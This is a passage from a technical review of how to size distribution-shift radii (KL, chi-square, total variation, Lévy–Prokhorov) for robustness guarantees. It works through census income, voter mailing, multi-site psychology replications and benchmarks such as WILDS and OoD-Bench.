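Including the starting error rate would raise these lower bounds. The error rate rose from 18.3% in California to 28.6% in Puerto Rico, so the KL divergence is at least 0.031 and the chi-square divergence is at least 0.071.

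As a check, Liu and colleagues created a covariate shift within California by training on mostly younger people and testing on mostly older ones. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and the method attributed none of the loss to conditional shift.

The pattern extends beyond the seven chosen pairs. Among 169 pairs of places with a drop of more than 8 points, conditional shift accounted for most of the loss in 87.2%, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. The study's code repository, *WhyShift* by LJSthu, counts every pair with a drop of more than 5 points. An income model trained in California lost that much in 14 of 50 other places (49 states and Puerto Rico). Models trained in Connecticut, Massachusetts and South Dakota lost that much in 24, 22 and 9 places, respectively. Conditional shift accounted for most of the loss in 67 of these 69 cases.

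Accuracy fell by 5 points or less in 131 of the 200 income pairs, so a large drop is far from certain. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares regions, using an income threshold of $56,000, and reports a gap of only 1.25 points. That gap implies a shift of at least 0.0125 in total variation, 0.0003 in KL divergence and 0.0006 in chi-square. Using these minimum values as radii would still let a one-in-a-million failure become about 90 times as likely under KL and 26 times as likely under chi-square.

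Larger samples don't remove these differences. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) treats each state as a study site and estimates the share of people in another state who earn more than $50,000. The state samples are large, so ordinary confidence intervals are narrow. These intervals account for sampling error but not for the shift, so they miss the true share much more often than they should.

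### A missing feature

Liu and colleagues suspected that conditional shift is common in such data because the records leave out things that affect the outcome. Comparing California with Puerto Rico, they found that outcomes for people with the same features differed most among college-educated people in business, education and similar jobs. These jobs usually depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish.

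The income task's features don't include how well a person speaks English, but the underlying survey records it. When Liu and colleagues added that feature, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. For South Dakota, the same feature made no significant difference.

The data-processing inequality implies that adding a feature can't reduce any f-divergence between the two places. The distance between the full records therefore stayed the same or grew while the model's loss fell by four fifths. The old model's errors can still be computed from the longer records, so the total variation floor of 0.103 still applies, as does any guarantee built on it. A developer who used this distance as the radius would see no benefit from the feature, except possibly a lower source error rate.

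Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, measure how far the population must move before a given model becomes unacceptable, using models trained on California's income data. Their measure combines moving records with reweighting them. If only reweighting is allowed, with KL divergence as its measure and errors as the loss, the result reduces to the two-coin formula, up to a constant factor. One of their models is right 82% of the time, and they set the unacceptable error rate at 40%. By that formula, the KL divergence must be at least about 0.13 for the error rate to reach 40%. The lower bound for Puerto Rico, 0.031, is well below this, but the actual divergence could be higher.

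### From one census year to another

Wicker and colleagues also compared data from different years between 2015 and 2021, and found smaller distances between years than between states. *Explanation Shift* (2023) found a similar pattern by comparing how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions on old and new data. For an income model trained on California data from 2014, California in 2018 was closer to the training data than any other state, and Kansas was the furthest away.

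Smaller shifts can still reduce performance. The insurance model trained on New York in 2010 lost 6.4 points by 2017. Liu and colleagues attributed only 13% of this loss to conditional shift, and the repository's counts are consistent with that. In both New York and California, performance fell by more than 5 points in two of the three later years, and covariate shift accounted for most of each drop.

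*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) reports a different pattern of change over time. In its comparison of income data from 2014 and 2018 within each state, the outcome shifts by about 0.1 and every other variable by less than 0.01. If the inputs barely change while the outcome does, most of the shift must be in the outcome given the inputs. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. The income outcome has a fixed threshold of $50,000, so rising wages carry people over it even if their jobs, education and hours stay the same, and nothing similar applies to the insurance outcome.

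A developer who chooses the radius by measuring only how the inputs change from year to year would get a small value for the income task and miss the part of the shift that matters most.

### A KL radius for a voter mailing

The voting data come from an experiment before the August 2006 primary election in Michigan. Researchers sent letters to randomly chosen households and recorded who voted. There were five options:

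- no letter
- a reminder of the civic duty to vote
- a notice that researchers would be observing whether the voter voted
- the household's own voting record
- the household's record together with those of its neighbours

Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, used the records of 180,002 voters in 101 cities to learn a policy, a rule that decides which letter, if any, to send each voter based on characteristics such as age and past voting. The value of a policy is the share of people who vote minus an amount set for each option, from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the letter about neighbours. The paper sets these amounts close to the average turnout under each option, so most policies have a value near zero.

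The researchers wanted a policy that would work in a city that had supplied no data. Their method finds the policy with the best value under the worst distribution in a KL ball. To choose the ball's radius, they held out one city, randomly drew 20 of the remaining 100, and estimated the KL divergence of those 20 from the other 80 by adding the part for the inputs X and the part for the outcome Y given X.

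The part for X compares the voters' characteristics. The part for Y given X uses one logistic regression for each group of cities to predict whether a person votes under each option. It averages the divergence between the two regressions' predictions over the voters in the 20 cities.

They repeated the split 100 times. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

Blanchet and colleagues call the choice of a radius such as 0.2 "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure", and they trained policies at four radii. They also offer a way to choose the radius without data on shifts. The decision maker sets the largest acceptable loss of value if no shift occurs, much like an insurance premium, and takes the largest radius that keeps the loss within that limit.

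They then repeated the exercise with each of the 101 cities held out in turn. The table gives the 5th and 20th percentiles across the held-out cities. The last two columns give the KL failure formula's result for each radius.

| KL radius | Value, worst 5% of cities | Value, worst 20% of cities | Worst case for a failure of 0.001 | Worst case for a failure of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
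| 0 (ordinary policy) | −0.110 | −0.036 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | −0.101 | −0.022 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | −0.079 | −0.022 | 0.063 | 0.022 |
| 0.3 | −0.068 | −0.019 | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| 0.4 | −0.068 | −0.020 | 0.107 | 0.041 |

The robust policies did better than the ordinary policy in the cities where the ordinary policy did badly, and their average value was about the same as its 0.039. Raising the radius to 0.3 gave most of the gain. At 0.4 the policy was almost trivial because it sent letters to almost no one.

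Part of the spread between cities is sampling noise. In a city with 100 voters, the standard error of a policy's estimated value is about 0.06 if the policy sends nothing and about 0.14 if it sends one kind of letter. The second figure is larger because only one voter in nine received that letter.

The KL ball helped find a cautious policy here, but its guarantee is loose even for this task. Turnout without a letter was about 30%. A ball of radius 0.2 includes populations in which only 5% vote, so a policy that sends nothing could have a value as low as −0.25. The policy trained at that radius had a value above −0.079 in 95% of the held-out cities.

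### When the KL divergence is infinite

Blanchet and colleagues could get a finite KL divergence only by merging categories. They grouped birth years because the divergence is infinite if even one voter in the 20 cities was born in a year that no voter in the other 80 was born in. The recorded characteristics also include the city, which would have made the divergence infinite in every split, because no voter in the 20 cities lives in any of the other 80.

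Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, take this as a reason to abandon KL. They point out that a natural way to choose a radius is to split the training data in two and measure the distance between the parts. With KL, that radius can be infinite even if the parts are nearly the same, as in their invented example of two groups of patients whose ages differ only at 55 and 60.

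They also object that KL doesn't account for how far apart the values are. In another invented example, two populations both have a KL divergence of 0.21 from the source, although one contains fewer high-risk patients than the source and the other resembles it. The Wasserstein distance from the source, with squared differences as the cost, is 2.07 for the population with fewer high-risk patients and 1.42 for the other. Wasserstein distance therefore separates the two, but a larger distance here doesn't mean more danger.

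Merging categories is a fair answer to the first objection if the policy uses only the merged categories. Its value then depends only on the distribution of the merged data, so the ball needs to contain only that distribution. If the policy can split voters more finely, the radius doesn't apply to it. Merging also lowers the estimate, so coarser categories would have given a smaller radius from the same voters.

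Finer categories add noise. With K equally likely categories, and samples of n and m voters from identical populations, the estimated KL divergence averages about (K − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m). If the 20 cities hold about 36,000 voters and the 80 about 144,000, this is 0.017 for 1,000 categories. Ten age groups, two sexes, five household sizes and six yes/no voting records make 6,400 categories, for which the noise alone would be about 0.11, more than half of the 0.2 radius.

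### Twenty cities and one city

The radius describes how far 20 cities, pooled together, lie from 80 others, but the policy is used in one city at a time. Pooling cities averages out their differences. Suppose turnout is 30% in the source, 20% in one new city and 40% in another of the same size. The two new cities have a combined turnout of 30%, so their pooled KL divergence from the source is zero. Their separate divergences are 0.026 and 0.023.

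The KL divergence of a mixture from the source is never larger than the average divergence of its parts, so single cities are on average at least as far from the 80 cities as the 20 pooled cities are. A radius of 0.2 that covers 90% of the pooled splits may therefore cover a smaller share of single cities. Estimating the divergence of each city directly would require far more voters per city, because small samples inflate the estimate.

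The bounds on rare failures are already too high at a radius of 0.2, and a larger radius would make them worse. To keep a failure at or below 1% throughout a KL ball of radius 0.2, its probability in the source cities would have to be about eight in a trillion. Even if none of the 180,002 voters recorded in the experiment had experienced the failure, the upper bound on its probability would still be about 17 in a million.

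## Psychology experiments repeated at many sites

When psychologists repeat an experiment in many laboratories, they try to keep everything the same except the participants. Every site uses the same treatment and outcome measure, so differences in the results come from sampling error, the participants or small departures from the protocol. The sites also record characteristics such as age and gender. An analyst can therefore estimate both the covariate shift and the conditional shift between any two sites, and check a prediction for one site against its actual result.

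*Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) analyses two such projects. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites tested 13 findings, such as the effect of describing a choice in terms of gains or of losses. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested 10 hypotheses about moral judgment in 29 groups of participants. Together the projects contain 680 studies at 65 sites, which the paper groups into 25 hypotheses. The recorded characteristics of participants include political ideology, gender, age, education and income.

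For each hypothesis, they took every pair of sites and treated one as the source and the other as the target. They predicted the target's result from the source's full data and the characteristics of the target's participants, then compared the prediction with the real result.

### How much the recorded characteristics explain

An earlier study looked at single pairs, each made up of an original experiment and its replication. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, split the difference between the two estimated effects into four parts:

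- sampling variability, including the bias that arises when journals publish only significant results
- covariate shift, estimated by reweighting the replication's participants to match the original ones
- mediation shift, a change in how the treatment affects an intermediate variable such as mood
- residual factors, which cover everything else

In one case, 82 students in Maastricht watched a video of a car crash. Half then thought about it while following a moving dot with their eyes, and the rest while looking at a still dot. On average, the first group answered 1.14 fewer of 15 questions about the crash correctly. A replication with 120 students in California found a difference of only 0.09. The replicators suspected that depression explained the smaller difference, because more than 13% of their participants had moderate or severe depression scores and none of the original participants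 did.

Reweighting the Californian students by depression, age, gender and initial memory ratings made little or no difference to the gap. Matching the treatment's effect on how vivid and emotional the memories were also made little or no difference. Sampling variability could not explain the gap either, which leaves some unrecorded difference. A second replication, in the Netherlands, also found little or no effect, so nationality is an unlikely explanation.

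The two estimates differ by 1.05 questions, or 7% of the scale. The rule used for the SQuAD scores implies that the total variation distances for the two groups add up to at least 0.07, so the distance between the two experiments is at least 0.035. This lower bound ignores sampling error, which is large with so few participants. A total variation radius of this size would allow a one-in-a-million failure to have a probability of 0.035.

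In another case, 69 students in California valued delayed payments about $3 higher on average after watching a comedy clip. In a British replication with 168 students, the clip lowered the valuations by about 6 cents. The replication team thought the clip had failed to improve anyone's mood, but reweighting their data to match the original students' moods did not shrink the gap between the two results. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler think publication bias or an unrecorded factor is a more likely explanation.

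The large projects show the same pattern. Jin and colleagues built prediction intervals meant to contain the target's result 95% of the time. Intervals that assumed no shift missed the result too often. Two standard corrections for the recorded characteristics did not solve the problem and sometimes made coverage worse, because the corrected intervals understated the remaining uncertainty.

### Two shifts on one scale

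In these results, as in the WhyShift results for US states, conditional shift seems larger than covariate shift. But a comparison in the units of the outcome mixes how far a variable shifts with how much it matters, so Jin and colleagues divided each shift by a standard deviation.

Suppose an experiment gives the treatment to each participant with probability ½. Let φ be twice the outcome for a treated participant and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one, so that the average of φ is the treatment effect. Let φ_P(x) be the source average of φ among people with characteristics x. The two measures are

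conditional shift = E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)] / sd_P(φ − φ_P(X))

covariate shift = √( (1/L) Σ (E_Q[X_ℓ] − E_P[X_ℓ])² / Var_P(X_ℓ) )

where E_P and E_Q are averages over the source and the target, and L is the number of characteristics, which the formula takes to be uncorrelated. If four characteristics differ between two sites by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 standard deviations, the covariate shift is 0.19.

On this scale, the covariate shift was at least as large as the conditional shift for most pairs of sites. The two shifts also tended to rise together. For example, both were generally larger between a site in the United States and one abroad than between two sites in the United States.

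The ratio of conditional to covariate shift was roughly normally distributed, and Jin and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of 0.75 as a reasonable basis for a bound. If this were exact, the conditional shift would be smaller than the covariate shift in about 82% of pairs and at most 1.47 times as large in 95% of pairs.

Recorded characteristics can explain little of the change in an effect even when the shift in them is as strong as the conditional shift. Suppose they account for 4% of the variance of φ, and that the part of φ that depends on them and the remaining part each shift by 0.2 of their own standard deviation. The first part then changes the effect by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 standard deviations of φ, and the remaining part changes it by 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196. Conditional shift therefore makes up 83% of the total change.

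Sampling noise accounts for some of the agreement between the two measures. If two sites with 100 participants each drew from identical populations, both measures would still typically be around 0.14. But noise can't explain everything, because intervals that allow only for noise excluded too many of the results.

### Many small disturbances

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a random-shift model. The model divides all possible participants, described by their recorded and unrecorded characteristics, into M small groups of equal probability. To produce the target distribution, it multiplies each group's probability by its own random factor W, with mean 1, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The factors are independent, so the shift has no preferred direction. Treatment assignment does not shift, because the experimenters control it.

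If M is large, the difference between the source and target sample averages of any measurement f on the participants is approximately normal, with variance

(1/n_P + 1/n_Q + δ²) Var_P(f), where δ² = Var(W)/M

and n_P and n_Q are the numbers of participants. The first two terms are ordinary sampling error. The random shift adds δ², which has the same value for every measurement, so an analyst can estimate it from the recorded characteristics and apply it to outcomes that nobody has yet observed.

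For treatment effects, the model predicts that the conditional shift will tend to be smaller than the covariate shift. This is because the conditional shift is divided by a standard deviation that includes variation from the random assignment of treatments, which doesn't shift. A failure rate involves no random assignment, so the model predicts that its two shifts are equally strong.

A worst-case ball gives a very different result for the same shift. Suppose there are 1,000 groups, 50 of which are failures, so the source failure rate is 5%. If each factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the chi-square divergence between source and target is about 0.25, the KL divergence about 0.13 and the total variation distance about 0.25. The table compares the upper bounds on the target failure rate.

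| Assumption about the shift | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Random shift, 95% range | 5.7% |
| Any shift within chi-square 0.25 | 15.9% |
| Any shift within KL 0.13 | 19.4% |
| Any shift within total variation 0.25 | 30% |

Under the random-shift model, the factors for the 50 failure groups mostly cancel out, whereas the chi-square bound allows all 50 groups to become 3.2 times as common at once. In general, the largest change in an average that a chi-square ball permits is √M times the typical change under a random shift of the same divergence, where M is the number of groups. With 100,000 groups instead of 1,000, the divergences and their bounds would stay the same, but a random shift would barely change the failure rate.

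Jin and colleagues also tested a KL ball on the real data. They centred it on a distribution that combines the target's characteristics with the source's outcomes, and set its radius to the 99th percentile of the estimated divergences over all pairs of sites. (Their formula puts the target second, the reverse of the order used here.) The resulting intervals reached 95% coverage, but the radius can't be calculated in practice because it requires the target outcomes.

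Intervals based on the assumption that the conditional shift was no larger than the covariate shift also reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses, and were much shorter. Their coverage was higher than a standard deviation of 0.75 would suggest, so that figure is probably conservative for many of the hypotheses. When the researchers instead calibrated the ratio of the two shifts on other experiments at the same sites, coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were nearly as short as those computed from the true ratios.

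### A test on the Pipeline data

*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, by two of the same researchers, uses the random-shift model to estimate a target result. It chooses δ² to account for the differences in recorded characteristics that are not due to sampling error. For example, if two sites have 100 participants each and the squared standardised differences average 0.05, sampling error accounts for 0.02, so the estimate of δ² is 0.03.

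The basic estimator trains a model to predict outcomes from characteristics, then averages the predictions over the source and target participants together, giving the source participants less weight as δ² grows. With 100 participants at each site, the source participants get half the weight if δ is 0 and a third if δ is 0.1. Standard methods reweight individual source participants, then average over the target participants alone. A second version of the estimator first reweights any characteristics that seem to differ systematically, such as age at a hospital that specialises in older patients, and treats the remaining shift as random.

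On the ten Pipeline hypotheses, the two estimators that corrected only for covariates had low coverage and large errors. The estimators that allowed for random shift had reliable coverage, and the basic version reduced the typical error by up to 40% on one hypothesis. Reweighting individuals can make estimates worse here because it adjusts for chance differences between sites, which makes the weights unstable.

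The 2025 analysis used the same data to support the model, so the test is not independent evidence for it. In simulations built to satisfy the model, the coverage of the covariate-only methods fell as the random shift grew, even when their estimates were about as accurate.

### A radius for the part nobody can see

A certifier who has only inputs from the target can measure the covariate shift but not the conditional shift. These results offer a way to set a radius for the conditional shift. The squared standardised change in a failure rate is the chi-square divergence between the source and target Bernoulli distributions of failure. If the standardised change is at most 0.1, the worst-case chi-square formula applies with a radius of 0.01.

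Under the random-shift model, the standardised change in a failure rate is roughly normal with standard deviation δ, so 95% of targets lie below 1.645δ. Squaring this bound gives a radius of about 2.7δ². The table uses this radius, and its headings give the failure rates after adjusting for covariates.

| δ, estimated from characteristics | Chi-square radius | Bound for a failure rate of 5% | Bound for 0.001 | Bound for one in a million |
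|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 6.8% | 0.0036 | 0.00008 |
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 8.6% | 0.0062 | 0.00017 |
| 0.2 | 0.108 | 12.2% | 0.0114 | 0.00033 |

The bounds are tight enough for many uses at a 5% failure rate, but not for rare failures. The bounds for rare failures also go far beyond what the experiments tested, because the projects measured average effects and their data can't show how an event with a probability of one in 1,000 shifts between sites. The normal approximation also breaks down for an event smaller than one of the model's groups. In the earlier example, such an event could become at most about 1.5 times as common, but only because the model assumes that everyone in a group shifts together.

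The radius applies to one failure event chosen in advance, not to every event at once as a full ball does. It also covers 95% of targets, not all. Conformal methods that treat covariate and conditional shift separately need a radius of this kind for the conditional part.

The calibration can fail if recruitment controls the characteristics it relies on. If every site recruits to the same quotas for age, gender and education, the measured covariate shift is close to zero, and so is the radius, even if the sites differ greatly in unrecorded ways. Jin and colleagues advise a worst-case analysis in that case.

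A third dataset covered four hypotheses and 13 groups of participants that researchers had picked for their diversity. The covariate shift still exceeded the conditional shift for most pairs, but by a wider margin, so the intervals were valid but too wide. The margin was probably wider because researchers diversify the characteristics they can observe.

The sites in the two main projects were also unusually alike. Laboratories volunteered for Many Labs 1, while the leader of the Pipeline project invited laboratories with participants in whom theory predicted the original findings would replicate. All the laboratories tried to follow a common protocol, which a company deploying a system in a new city has no reason to do.

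The state income data from the last section are a harder test. In *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, allowing for random shift substantially improved coverage on these data, but the intervals still missed too often for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee, possibly because the outcome shifts more between states than the recorded characteristics do. The paper suggests using a larger δ² for the outcome than the characteristics imply, but the target's inputs alone don't determine how much larger.

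## Benchmark collections of real shifts

Makers of machine learning benchmarks look for datasets in which a new hospital, camera or year makes models fail. Their collections therefore contain some of the largest natural shifts with published error rates, and a few researchers have estimated the distances between the original and shifted data.

### What WILDS contains

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled the ten datasets in *WILDS* with specialists in each field. Each item is labelled with a domain, such as the hospital that prepared a tissue slide or the camera that took a photograph. In some datasets, none of the target domains appear in the source. In others, the target is one subgroup of the source population. The table gives the performance of models trained in the ordinary way, in per cent except for PovertyMap.

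| Dataset and task | What changes | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Same model in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Yes |
| Camelyon17, tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | Yes |
| RxRx1, genetic treatments seen in cells | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | No |
| OGB-MolPCBA, laboratory test results of molecules | Molecular structure | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | No |
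| GlobalWheat, wheat heads in field photographs | Country | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 | No |
| CivilComments, toxic online comments | Group mentioned | Accuracy, overall and worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | Yes |
| FMoW, land use in satellite images | Year and region | Accuracy, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | No |
| PovertyMap, wealth from satellite images | Country | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 | No |
| Amazon, star ratings of reviews | Reviewer | Accuracy, overall and 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | Yes |
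| Py150, code completion | Code repository | Accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 | Yes |

In the rows marked "No", the two figures come from different models. For FMoW, for example, one model was trained only on images taken before 2013, and the other was also trained on some later images. Koh and colleagues tested both on images from 2016 onwards. They prefer this comparison where it is feasible because the later images might be harder, in which case one model's drop in performance from old to new images would overstate the harm done by training only on old images.

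A robust guarantee requires comparing one fixed model's performance on the earlier and later images, and it has to cover any added difficulty in the later ones. Both FMoW figures describe performance on the same images, so the difference between them doesn't imply any distance between the earlier and later images. Wild-Time, a 2022 benchmark by some of the same researchers, focuses on change over time, with data such as yearbook portraits, news headlines and hospital records. The New York insurance model is still the best example of a temporal shift with a lower bound, where the total variation distance between 2010 and 2017 is at least 0.064.

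WILDS is also selective. Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with large performance drops, and they list several real shifts that caused no such drop, including driving images from different places and product reviews from different years. Radii based on WILDS therefore describe harmful shifts rather than typical ones.

### Error gaps as distances

Camelyon17 and Py150 each test one model on two distributions, so the gap in its accuracy implies a minimum divergence between them. iWildCam also tests one model, but its metric, macro F1, averages a score over species instead of photographs, so it isn't a failure probability. For FMoW, Koh and colleagues separately give one model's accuracy on later images from the Americas (55.3%) and Africa (32.8%), which allows a comparison between regions. The last two columns use the minimum divergences as radii for a failure with a source probability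 of one in a million.

| Shift | Source error | Target error | Total variation | KL | Chi-square | Rare failure, KL | Rare failure, chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 6.8% | 29.7% | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.827 | 0.026 | 0.0009 |
| Code, new repositories | 24.6% | 32.1% | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Satellite images, Americas to Africa | 44.7% | 67.2% | 0.225 | 0.103 | 0.205 | 0.012 | 0.0005 |
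| Comments, all to worst group | 7.8% | 44.0% | 0.362 | 0.482 | 1.82 | 0.049 | 0.0013 |

The KL floor for the new hospital is about seven times the largest one for the rebuilt ImageNet. The likely cause, according to earlier work that Koh and colleagues cite, is that hospitals stain their slides differently. Accuracy varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 5.2 points at the source hospitals and 6.4 at the new one. The floor is still valid because the divergence formula is convex, so a floor computed from average error rates can't exceed the largest floor from any single run.

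The row for comments understates its distance considerably. The worst group there is a subset of the same test comments, such as the toxic ones that mention a particular religion. If a subgroup makes up a share s of the source, each of its members is 1/s times as common in the target as in the source, and the distances have exact values:

- total variation = 1 − s
- KL divergence = ln(1/s)
- chi-square divergence = 1/s − 1

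The source's errors include the subgroup's errors, so 0.44s can't exceed 0.078, and s is at most 0.177. Total variation is therefore at least 0.82, KL divergence at least 1.73 and chi-square at least 4.6.

A divergence ball large enough to include this subgroup gives a nearly useless bound. At a KL radius of 1.73, a one-in-a-million failure could reach a probability of 0.16. But the density ratio for a subgroup with share s is at most 1/s, so the same failure has a probability of at most 5.6 in a million in a subgroup with a 17.7% share, and 100 in a million in one with a 1% share. An operator who expects only the mix of known groups to change gets a far better bound from the groups' shares than from any f-divergence.

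### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Error gaps give only lower bounds on the size of a shift. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, tried to measure the shifts directly, splitting each into two parts. They assume that some features of an input, such as an aeroplane's shape, determine its label, and that others, such as the colour of the sky, don't. Let z be the features of the second kind, with density p(z) in the source and q(z) in the target.

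Diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features that occur in only one of the two datasets

Correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features that occur in both

If a fifth of the target has features that the source lacks, and a tenth of the source has features that the target lacks, diversity shift is ½(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15. Correlation shift measures how much the probability of each label changes for the same features. Suppose there are two labels, and half of all pictures are red and half are green. Red pictures have the first label 10% of the time in the source and 90% in the target, while green pictures have it 90% of the time in the source and 10% in the target. The correlation shift is 0.8.

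Diversity shift is one part of the total variation distance, so it can't exceed the whole.

To estimate diversity shift and correlation shift, Ye and colleagues train a neural network to tell source items from target items, given each item and its label. They take the eight numbers the network computes for each item just before its decision, and fit a smooth density to them for the source, the target and the two pooled. They then draw 10,000 random points from the pooled density. A point counts towards diversity shift if either dataset's density there is below 10⁻¹², and towards correlation shift if both are above 0.0005.

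The table gives some of their estimates, averaged over five runs, and the accuracy of a model with ordinary training in the target.

| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Accuracy in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 81.5% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 63.3% |
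| Terra Incognita | Camera-trap location | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 42.6% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 94.7% |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.00 | not tested |
| Coloured MNIST | Colour that goes with each digit class | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 | 29.9% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen to defeat classifiers | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.06 ± 0.05 | not tested |

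The coloured digits provide a check on the estimates, because the experimenters set the size of the shift. If colour is the only feature that matters, four versions of the dataset should have correlation shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18, which rank the shifts correctly but are 10 to 20% below the expected values.

### An estimate above the maximum

The estimated diversity shift of 1.07 for Camelyon17 exceeds the maximum possible value, which Ye and colleagues prove is 1. The excess comes from the last step of the calculation. Each random point that counts adds |p̂ − q̂|/ŵ to a running total, where p̂, q̂ and ŵ are the fitted source, target and pooled densities. Half the average of these terms is an unbiased estimate of a quantity that is at most 1, but a single estimate can exceed 1 by chance.

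If ŵ were exactly the average of p̂ and q̂, no term could exceed 2 and the estimate would stay within the limit. But Ye and colleagues fit the three densities separately, in eight dimensions. Where the pooled density is much lower than the others, a few points can contribute very large terms. Single estimates for PACS, with a different network architecture, were as high as 2.68.

For Camelyon17, the error bar of 0.80 matters more than the excess, because the result is consistent with values from about 0.3 up to the maximum of 1, which give very different guarantees. Only the lower bound of 0.229 from the error rates is secure. Ye and colleagues also trained a network to separate the hospitals, and its accuracy could have given another lower bound that doesn't depend on the density estimates.

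### ImageNet-A and the missing part of the shift

ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that its makers collected to defeat ImageNet classifiers. Its estimated diversity shift of 0.02 and correlation shift of 0.06 are among the smallest in the benchmark, but its error rates are among the worst. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) found that ResNet-50's accuracy was 91.8 points lower on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The average gap across all the paper's models was 87 points.

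A gap of 0.918 means that total variation is at least 0.918, KL divergence at least 1.69 and chi-square at least 3.37. If the 0.02 were a total variation radius, the error rate could rise by at most two percentage points.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the definitions leave out a large part of what total variation measures. If a kind of picture occurs in both datasets with the same label, but is rare in one and common in the other, it adds nothing to diversity shift or correlation shift. ImageNet-A fits this description well, because its photographs show ordinary objects that also appear in ImageNet, but nearly all of them are of a sort that classifiers get wrong. In the earlier example of a normal measurement that moves up by half a standard deviation, diversity shift and correlation shift are both zero if the label depends only on the measurement, although total variation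 is 0.197. The estimation method leaves out even more, because it ignores any point where the lower of the two densities is between 10⁻¹² and 0.0005.

The estimated correlation shift for ImageNetV2, by contrast, looks too high. It is 0.49 ± 0.10, about the same as for the coloured digits, although the dataset is a careful replication of the original test set. Much of this estimate may be noise, because ImageNetV2 has only ten pictures per class, far too few to fit an eight-dimensional density for each class.

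### The Lévy–Prokhorov ball

A new camera slightly changes the light and angle of every photograph and adds a few photographs unlike any in the source data. Neither total variation nor a Wasserstein distance describes this mixture well. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a ball with two radii, where every data point may move by up to ε and a fraction ρ of the points may move any distance. When ε = 0, this is a total variation ball of radius ρ. When ρ = 0, it limits how far any point can move, whereas an ordinary Wasserstein ball limits the average distance moved.

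The failure bound follows directly. A case can fail in the target if it lies within ε of failure in the source, or if it belongs to the fraction that moves freely, so

q = P(d(X, A) ≤ ε) + ρ

where d(X, A) is again the distance from a case to the nearest failure. In the braking example, with ten equally likely margins from 0 to 9 metres, ε = 1 metre and ρ = 0.05 give q = 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25.

In the earlier example, one case in a million failed and every other case was 1 metre from failure. An ordinary Wasserstein radius of 0.1 metres raised q to about 0.1. Setting ε to 0.1 metres instead leaves q at one in a million, because no case can move the full metre. But q can never be lower than ρ, so a free fraction of even 0.001 rules out any claim about one-in-a-million failures.

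Aolaritei and colleagues apply the ball to prediction sets, with the negative logarithm of the model's probability for a label as its score. If F(t) is the share of correct labels with scores up to t in the source, the lowest coverage that a threshold of t can have anywhere in the ball is

F(t − ε) − ρ

To guarantee 90% coverage, the analyst takes the source quantile at level 0.9 + ρ instead of 0.9 and adds ε to it. A finite sample lowers the guarantee slightly, to 89.9% with 1,000 calibration cases and ρ = 0.02.

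This also explains why ρ must stay below 0.1. At ρ = 0.1, a shift could give the worst possible score to a tenth of the correct labels, which is all the misses a 90% set allows. The required quantile is then at level 1, the highest score a correct label can have, so only a set containing every label is safe. For a 99.9% set, ρ must stay below 0.001.

The total variation floor for the new hospital in Camelyon17 is 0.229, more than twice the limit for a 90% set. If the ball used ρ alone and had to cover the slides themselves, every prediction set would contain both tumour and no tumour. As with the chi-square sets, however, the ball only has to contain the distribution of scores. If the score changes by at most k per unit of distance between inputs, a ball of radii ε and ρ around the data becomes one of radii kε and ρ around the scores.

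### Camera traps

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on iWildCam, which has 182 animal species. They set the thresholds on photographs taken by the training cameras on other dates, then tested the prediction sets on photographs from new cameras. They plotted coverage for each pair of ε from 0 to 2 and ρ from 0 to 0.02 that they tried.

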